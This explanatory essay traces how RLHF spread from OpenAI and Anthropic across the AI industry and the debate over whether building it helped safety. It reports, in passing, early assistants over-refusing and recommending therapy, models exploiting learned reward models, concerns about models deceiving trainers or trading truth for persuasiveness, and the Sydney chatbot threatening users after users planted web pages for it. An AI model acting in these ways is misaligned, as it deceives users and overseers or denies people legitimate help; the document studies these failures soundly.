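# How RLHF spread from OpenAI and Anthropic across the AI industry, and what it shows about safety techniques

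## What RLHF is and what OpenAI and Anthropic first showed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, motivated partly by worries about the safety of advanced AI, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) applied it to general-purpose assistants, and nearly every chatbot developer has since adopted it or a method derived from it.

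People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, disagree about whether safety researchers did good by developing RLHF, which also made chatbots much more useful. They also disagree about whether RLHF's spread is a reason to expect less careful developers to adopt other safety techniques. Both questions depend on what RLHF does, how much it improved on simpler training, and what it cost. The first evidence on these points comes from a handful of papers from 2017 to 2022.

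### How the method works

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on web pages. A base model continues whatever text it receives, which may not be what the user wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. That is a reasonable continuation if the prompt came from a page of writing exercises, but it is useless to someone who wants a story. GPT-3 could do many such tasks if the user prepared the prompt carefully, but it did not do them reliably on request.

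OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained in three further steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, contractors (the papers call them labelers) wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

The second step produces a reward model. Labelers see several answers to the same prompt and rank them, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score, r, that accounts for the rankings. The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians have used since 1952:

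P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler would choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. Training adjusts the scores to minimize −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over all the comparisons. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so the choices that the model predicted badly change the model most. Labelers can also produce many comparisons with little work by ranking several answers at once. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine at a time, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

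In the third step the supervised model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Labelers play no part in this step, since the reward model stands in for them. The danger is that the model drifts into text unlike anything the labelers judged, where the scores mean little. So the training objective has a second term. PPO maximizes the average, over prompts x and answers y, of

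r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Take an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the supervised model. Its penalty is β times the logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β, and the answer has to earn at least that much extra reward to be worth the move. Raising β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Later variants change parts of this recipe (direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model), but the comparisons remain.

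### From backflips to summaries

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games, not language, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. With 700 such choices, the robots came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a scoring formula, from about 900 choices that took less than an hour of human time. Atari was harder, and with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert.

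Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, and added the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment degenerated into strings like "easily easily easily". With the penalty and 5,000 comparisons, the tuned model wrote cheerful continuations that labelers preferred 88% of the time. Summarization went less well, because after 60,000 labels the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers nevertheless preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers' explanation was that labelers in a hurry rewarded copying because it is quick to check. The reward model learned the labelers' preference for copying, which the researchers had not intended.

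The researchers saw again, overnight, that the method optimizes whatever the reward favors. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, and because labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, the model learned to produce nothing else.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fixed much of the labeling problem by training and monitoring labelers closely, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size), and people preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. As they optimized harder against the reward model, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked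 less.

The stated motive of the 2017 paper was to handle goals that are hard to write down, including tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it. The paper ties this to the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. In later papers, Stiennon and colleagues wanted eventually to reach tasks "where humans can't easily evaluate the quality of model outputs", and Ziegler and colleagues described their work as a step toward schemes such as debate, in which AI systems help people judge what other AI systems produce. RLHF alone is not enough for such tasks, since it relies on labelers who can tell good work from bad, and the copied summaries show how easily their judgment can fail. The researchers presented RLHF as a first step toward supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge, and Christiano later defended the research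 partly on that ground.

### InstructGPT, March 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, choosing people who did well on a test of spotting sensitive and harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Labelers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to about 33,000. The PPO step used another 31,000 prompts without labels. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which limits how well any reward model could predict their rankings.

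Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together took less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF run took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. These figures leave out trial runs and labelers' pay.

The best-known result is that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It is easy to read too much into this. GPT-3 had no fine-tuning at all, so the result credits the whole recipe, imitation of demonstrations included. The paper's opening chart actually scores every model by how often it beat the 175-billion-parameter *supervised* model, and on that chart GPT-3 comes last, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt does better, the supervised model better again, and RLHF best. Much of the distance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT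 was therefore covered before reinforcement learning began. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues report these head-to-head rates:

| Opponent (all 175 billion parameters) | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78 ± 4% |
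| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79 ± 4% |

The 73.4% figure is the relevant one for what RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning, and the 85% figure is for what the full recipe added to a base model. The RLHF model's margin over a well-prompted GPT-3 is no wider than its margin over the supervised model, even though the chart ranks the supervised model above the prompted GPT-3, but the error ranges overlap. Even the 73.4% figure does not cleanly compare reinforcement learning with imitation, because the RLHF model also drew on the rankings, a large body of human judgment that the supervised model did not train on. Stiennon and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap in their summarization work, where they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison.

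The preference seems reliable, because labelers who had produced none of the training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Results on safety were more mixed. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The results section, however, describes "small but significant improvements", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. InstructGPT showed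 no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

This is roughly what to expect from a model trained to do what users ask. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the labelers who produced the training data were told to put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they followed harmful instructions.

RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several standard benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP and a test of French-to-English translation. Safety researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a model safe. The concern is that developers may skip a safety technique if its tax is high. OpenAI reduced the tax by mixing ordinary web text back into the PPO step and rewarding the model for predicting it well. This recovered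 most of the loss, and the tuned model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, April 2022

A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) took up the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that InstructGPT's training had set aside. Anthropic collected separate data for each goal by having crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two possible replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the *more harmful* reply. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic skipped training the model to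 imitate human demonstrations and used a KL penalty so weak that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so they systematically favored the wrong answer. Early assistants gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user voiced displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the data. Refusing is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and because crowdworkers had picked the worse reply, the comparisons contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The final assistant was far harder to provoke than one trained for helpfulness alone, though crowdworkers judging only helpfulness still preferred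 the latter. By December, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) had replaced human preference judgments about harmlessness with judgments made by a model, known as AI feedback.

The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, the smallest model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5%.

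Model size made more difference to the alignment tax. Below about 10 billion parameters, RLHF lowered scores on many benchmarks. At 13 and 52 billion, it raised scores when the prompt included no worked examples and left them unchanged when it included some. Bai and colleagues called this an "alignment bonus" (others later called it a negative alignment tax) and pointed out that anyone experimenting only on small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion. However, nearly all the feedback concerned text from the 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small ones at a disadvantage. The bonus was also modest. RLHF improved the large models' programming, but giving the untuned programming model a good prompt worked slightly better.

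By the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence that RLHF made large models more pleasant to use with little or no loss of ability. But Bai and colleagues worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". They also warned that a developer could deliberately train a harmful system by reversing the sign of a harmlessness reward.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that language models could do harm, but they saw no such argument against releasing comparison data meant for alignment, and they criticized other research groups for keeping theirs private. Anthropic put the helpfulness comparisons online with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Other developers could now train a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons without first hiring their own labelers.

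## How RLHF reached nearly every chatbot developer

In early 2022 it was not obvious that a good chatbot needed reinforcement learning. Google's LaMDA did without it. In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with the model and mark its replies as sensible, specific or interesting, and in separate conversations as safe or unsafe. Google then trained LaMDA to predict those marks. LaMDA generated several candidate replies to each message, dropped those with low predicted safety and showed the user the remaining reply with the highest predicted quality. Google also used the predictions to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and trained the model to imitate them. The predictions stood in for human raters, much as a reward model does, but Google used them to choose replies and training examples, not as a reward.

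DeepMind applied RLHF to its assistant, Sparrow, in September 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behavior into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters chose the best of several replies in some conversations and tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule in others. These attempts succeeded 8% of the time against the final version. DeepMind trained some reward models to predict the raters' preferences and another to predict rule violations, then used reinforcement learning to optimize Sparrow for both. Glaese and colleagues noted that neither LaMDA nor BlenderBot 3, which Meta released that year, used reinforcement learning.

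As late as May 2023, only a few big companies, chiefly OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, used RLHF widely, though many others were working on it. Meta joined them in July with the chatbot it described in *Llama 2* (2023). Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download and modify its trained parameters. Other developers of open-weight models were slower. In October, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared a new model with nine other open chat models and listed seven of them as trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Of the nine, only Llama 2's chatbot had RLHF on human ratings. All three proprietary models in the comparison (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2) had it.

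### How the method traveled

Meta took much of its RLHF method from published papers. Its researchers based their reward model's loss on Ouyang and colleagues' and their reinforcement learning scheme on Stiennon and colleagues', and they cited Bai and colleagues on the conflict between helpfulness and safety. They also had annotators record how much better the preferred answer was, and changed the loss to −log σ(r_winner − r_loser − m), where the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. If m is 1 and the winner scores one point above the loser, the loss is still 0.69, the same as for a tie without the margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

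Some researchers took the method with them when they changed jobs. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and both also co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 assistant paper. Geoffrey Irving worked on OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2 and later moved to DeepMind, where he was the last-named author of the Sparrow paper. It is hard to say how much Irving's move mattered, because DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and already knew the method.

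Open datasets helped newcomers start using RLHF. While Meta waited for its own annotations, it trained its first reward models on public comparisons, including Anthropic's on helpfulness and harmlessness and OpenAI's on summaries. Meta kept using this data later because it seemed to do no harm, and it trained its final safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. But Meta also collected 1.4 million comparisons itself, and Anthropic's comparisons made up only about 6% of the 2.9 million total. The public data probably saved Meta some time, but a company able to pay for 1.4 million comparisons could have managed without it.

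Meta bought its annotations from outside vendors, so it did not have to recruit and train labelers as a research project would. *Llama 2* reports that the model's performance varied markedly with the choice of vendor, and Meta had to check the work. Meta stopped buying written demonstrations after collecting 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. It had annotators compare the model's answers instead. These comparisons arrived in weekly batches so that Meta could update the reward models as the chatbot's answers changed, which means a developer following Meta's approach has to keep paying for human feedback.

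Smaller developers found it cheaper to train on another chatbot's answers. In March 2023 a Stanford group built Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, released the same month, used real conversations. *Characteristic AI Agents via Large Language Models* (2024) describes its later version 1.5 as Llama 2 fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Neither project ran RLHF, but ChatGPT's answers already reflected OpenAI's RLHF, so a model trained to imitate them picks up some of RLHF's effects, including ones the developer may not want. Tunstall and colleagues trained on dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, and their first model prefaced answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences" even when someone asked how to clean a car, so they filtered such replies out.

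Open software lowered the cost further. To build Zephyr, a team at the AI company Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model, on public datasets using TRL, a free library for this kind of training. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The team then published its code, data and tutorials.

### From human ratings to AI feedback and checkable answers

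Human ratings were the expensive part of RLHF, and developers soon looked for ways to use fewer of them. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness but generated another 183,000 for harmlessness by having a model read two answers and pick the one that better fit a written principle. Anthropic still trained a reward model on the comparisons and used reinforcement learning.

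Zephyr's developers went further and used no human ratings. Their comparisons came from a public dataset called UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, the developers treated the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

They also did without reinforcement learning, by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced in May 2023. DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, which is to maximize the reward r minus the KL penalty. The best possible model for that objective has a known form: it gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model:

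r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Putting this reward into the usual loss for a reward model leaves

−log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x) ) )

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. At the start both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that the winner wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training makes the winner ten times as likely as it was and the loser a tenth as likely. With Zephyr's β of 0.1, the predicted chance rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49. The developer needs only a fixed file of comparisons and an ordinary training run, in which the model never has to write new answers.

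Zephyr also tests whether preference training helps because of the method or the extra data, a question InstructGPT left open. Tunstall and colleagues took a model that had already had one round of supervised fine-tuning and trained it on the UltraFeedback data in two ways. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the model started at 6.64. Imitating the top-ranked answers lowered its score to 6.19, while DPO on the same dataset raised it to 7.00. These results only weakly favor learning from comparisons over imitation. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, imitation again made the model worse, but DPO's gain over the starting model was well within the margin of error (86.1% against 85.7%). GPT-4 also both rated the training answers and graded the tests, and the researchers acknowledge that it tends to favor models that learned from it. Skipping supervised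 fine-tuning and going straight to DPO gave an MT-Bench score of 4.76, so the initial fine-tuning was still necessary.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, changed the source of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model to reason using verifiable rewards, which come from a program that compares mathematics answers with known solutions and runs tests on code. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training favors those with above-average rewards. It weights each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With this training and no human demonstrations, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

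The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back supervised fine-tuning and learned rewards. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, but another DeepSeek model judged them, comparing each pair four times with the answers in random order. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the learned rewards in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

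Later developers also combine several methods. The developers of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 model families released intermediate versions, so researchers can study each training stage separately. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses four versions of each model: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, and a final one after reinforcement learning, which for Tülu 3 relies on verifiable rewards. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, combined verifiable rewards with a system in which the model grades its own outputs against a written rubric.

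Human preference data plays a small part in two Chinese open-weight models of 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek associates RLHF with extensive human annotation for tasks that a program cannot check, and reports that it no longer trains reward models that rely on such annotation. Instead, the model being trained also judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging too. DeepSeek writes that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In *GLM-5* (2026), the developer Z.ai describes judging answers with a mixture of fixed rules, learned reward models and models that write out an evaluation. Z.ai also added answers by human experts, as examples to learn from rather than comparisons, because models that learned only from model-written text drifted toward verbose and formulaic prose.

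"RLHF" no longer strictly describes much of this training. Zephyr used neither human ratings nor reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 used reinforcement learning and a learned reward for helpfulness, but a model made the comparisons used to train that reward. As with InstructGPT, developers trained these systems to give answers preferred by a judge that stands in for a person. Nearly every developer has adopted RLHF or a descendant of it, but this does not mean that nearly every developer collects human feedback on a large scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish less about their training than the open-weight developers do, so they may use more human feedback than the open-weight models suggest.

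### What adopters kept and what they dropped

Developers could adopt RLHF without using it for safety. The table lists each developer's method and any separate safety objective, as the developer described them.

| Developer | Model | Date | Method | Separate safety objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA | January 2022 | Supervised fine-tuning, then filtering and ranking of candidate replies | Yes, a safety classifier |
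| DeepMind | Sparrow | September 2022 | RLHF | Yes, a reward model for rule violations |
| Meta | Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | Yes, a safety reward model |
| Hugging Face | Zephyr | October 2023 | Supervised fine-tuning on chatbot answers, then DPO on GPT-4's ratings | No |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Verifiable rewards, with learned rewards for general questions | Yes, a safety reward model |
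| Z.ai | GLM-5 | February 2026 | Verifiable rewards, then a mixture of rules and learned rewards | None among the three goals of its general training |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Verifiable rewards and a model acting as judge, then merging of specialist models | None in its account of post-training |

Meta kept more of the original method than other developers did, including the human comparisons, the reward model and the KL penalty. For most of the project, it replaced PPO with a simpler procedure, generating many answers and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. It used PPO only for the last version. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This kept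 helpfulness from offsetting a safety problem that the safety model detected. On Meta's test data, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Zephyr's developers took the opposite course. Tunstall and colleagues state that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and did not consider whether the model produced harmful outputs. They explain that suitable safety data is harder to put together when all of the training text comes from other models. The model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta / README.md*, reports that removing the datasets' "in-built alignment" raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful. It warns that the model is therefore likely to produce problematic text on request.

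Zephyr is a direct example of a developer gaining on a benchmark by leaving out safety behavior, though the example is easy to overstate. The card gives no figure for the gain. The team removed material from the training data, presumably refusals and disclaimers like those it had filtered from the GPT-3.5 dialogues, and some of it was probably useless for safety as well as annoying. Still, Zephyr shows that preference training can spread without the safety goals that OpenAI and Anthropic had attached to it, because developers can use the same software to train on whatever preferences they choose.

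Like Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 was trained with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also scored the reasoning before it. Each general question belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and the matching model scored the response.

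Chinese developers also had a legal reason to control what their chatbots produce. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, prohibit services offered to the public in mainland China from generating content such as incitement to subvert state power. Providers that discover illegal content must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. These rules may have encouraged DeepSeek to train a safety reward model, but they do not require RLHF, and a company can comply partly by filtering outputs. The political content they prohibit also differs from the harms that Anthropic's crowdworkers were looking for.

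The 2026 models are harder to classify. *GLM-5* lists correctness, "emotional intelligence" and quality on specific tasks as the goals of its general training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes post-training at length but mentions no separate safety reward, although DeepSeek had described one for R1. Both companies may still have trained their models for safety, since refusals can enter through supervised fine-tuning and a rubric for judging answers can include safety among other qualities. DeepSeek also writes that most of V4's post-training followed that of an earlier model, V3.2, so it may have seen no need to describe every part again.

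## Did safety researchers do good by developing RLHF?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, led OpenAI's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He published a defense of his work on RLHF in January 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI and two months after it launched ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disputed it in the comments. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, reopened the argument in August 2026 with a long and much angrier essay, *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026).

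### Christiano's defense

Christiano has thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it to act in ways that score well. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people often cannot tell what an action will lead to, and because a system might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, when it would be too late to correct it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to were not interested in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more boring reasons. He worked on RLHF to get those reasons out of the way.

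Christiano argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has built the basic solution. A researcher who warns that RLHF would fail in a particular way persuades few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure. More ambitious proposals also reuse parts of RLHF. Training AI systems for debate, for example, still requires learning a reward from an expensive overseer. Building RLHF also taught safety researchers how to turn a proposal on paper into a working system. But Christiano does not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as labelers being unable to tell whether an answer is correct.

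He then responds to several objections. One is that RLHF speeds up AI by making it more profitable. He replies that it was "just not that important to the bottom line", that imitation works nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and unpopular.

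Another objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it removes only the bad behavior people can see. Christiano answers that developers would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also use RLHF to create realistic failures on purpose, for instance by training a model against an overseer who is easy to fool.

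Some critics think RLHF is less safe than imitation. In ordinary text, well-argued passages also tend to be more accurate, and a model that only predicts text preserves that link. Labelers reward answers that *seem* well argued, so reinforcement learning may make answers seem better argued but less accurate. Sam Marks, a safety researcher who now leads a team at Anthropic, sketched how this could happen. In his example, one part of a model produces answers that are true and persuasive, another produces answers that are only persuasive, and the reward measures only persuasiveness. Choosing the most persuasive of many answers from the original model will still tend to select true ones. Reinforcement learning instead shifts the model toward whichever part produces the most persuasive answers. If that is the second part, the model's answers will no longer tend to be true.

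The KL penalty makes this less worrying because the ideal model under it only reweights the starting model's answers, much as filtering does. A real model may fall short of that ideal. Marks doubted that his example captured much of what goes wrong in practice, since heavy filtering also ends up favoring bad answers. Christiano thought RLHF was probably no more dangerous than imitation at a given level of usefulness, but he was unsure and wanted experiments.

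The objection he takes most seriously is that training on human judgments can never work for very capable systems. If that were true, he says, most of the benefits he claims would not be real. But he thinks the arguments for it mostly apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures.

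Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He put himself among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

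In the comments, he also said that the argument against his work he found most compelling was about timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the research that RLHF was supposed to enable therefore had to wait for larger models, and safety researchers could have spent those years on something else while other people developed RLHF.

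### Habryka's and Ngo's objections

Habryka wrote that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had thought a large commercial effect unlikely because companies would already be working on RLHF if it were so valuable.

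Ngo makes a broader complaint, that safety researchers stopped noticing when their work did the opposite of what they said it was for. OpenAI's WebGPT, for example, could browse the web, and part of the case for it was that looking things up would make a model more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can calculate that reliably.

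Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind and Anthropic. People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to general AI than reinforcement learning, the company's focus. Safety researchers there then built a large language model and applied reinforcement learning to it, which Ngo takes as evidence that the argument was insincere. He writes that Anthropic created a general assistant to have something to align. He adds that the better oversight methods that RLHF was meant to prepare for "never came", and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI systems.

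Marks defended the order of Christiano's work. He wrote in reply to Ngo that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, they could not have told whether good results came from the debating or just from the human labels. Another reply pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had praised the 2020 summarization paper at the time for measuring how optimizing too hard against a reward model makes results worse. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time".

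### How much RLHF added to supervised fine-tuning

Christiano believed ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues instead of RLHF. He attributed its success mainly to OpenAI training it to converse with ordinary users, making it easy to try, and releasing it to a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. If he was right, RLHF deserves little of the blame or credit for ChatGPT.

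He based this partly on two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One user in the thread had the opposite impression, having found text-davinci-002 poor at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed the data or other parts of the training between the two versions, and text-davinci-002 was already trained on a form of human feedback, model answers that human reviewers had rated highly.

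Ngo misdescribes the InstructGPT result he relies on. He quotes OpenAI's statement that labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but inserts a note wrongly saying that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. The relevant comparison is between models of equal size, where RLHF had a 73.4% win rate against supervised fine-tuning. That is substantial, but far from showing that RLHF is worth a hundredfold increase in size.

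The researcher Beth Barnes also suggested to Ngo that the result was inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please its labelers. Ngo first wrote that this did not change his point much, then conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He may have conceded too much, since outside labelers agreed with the original ones, though the two groups might have had similar tastes.

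Habryka found his favorite example a few weeks after the original exchange, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and was soon insulting and threatening users. He took it to be made with the next best method after RLHF, and concluded that this method did not produce anything a company could sell. But the claim that Sydney had no RLHF was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, which Ngo repeats as fact in 2026. Even if the guess is right, Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA did, though both lacked reinforcement learning. Sydney also searched the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

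However Sydney was trained, it illustrates a weakness in Christiano's evidence. Average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a company deciding whether to release one cares a great deal about its worst answers. RLHF may improve those more than it improves the typical answer.

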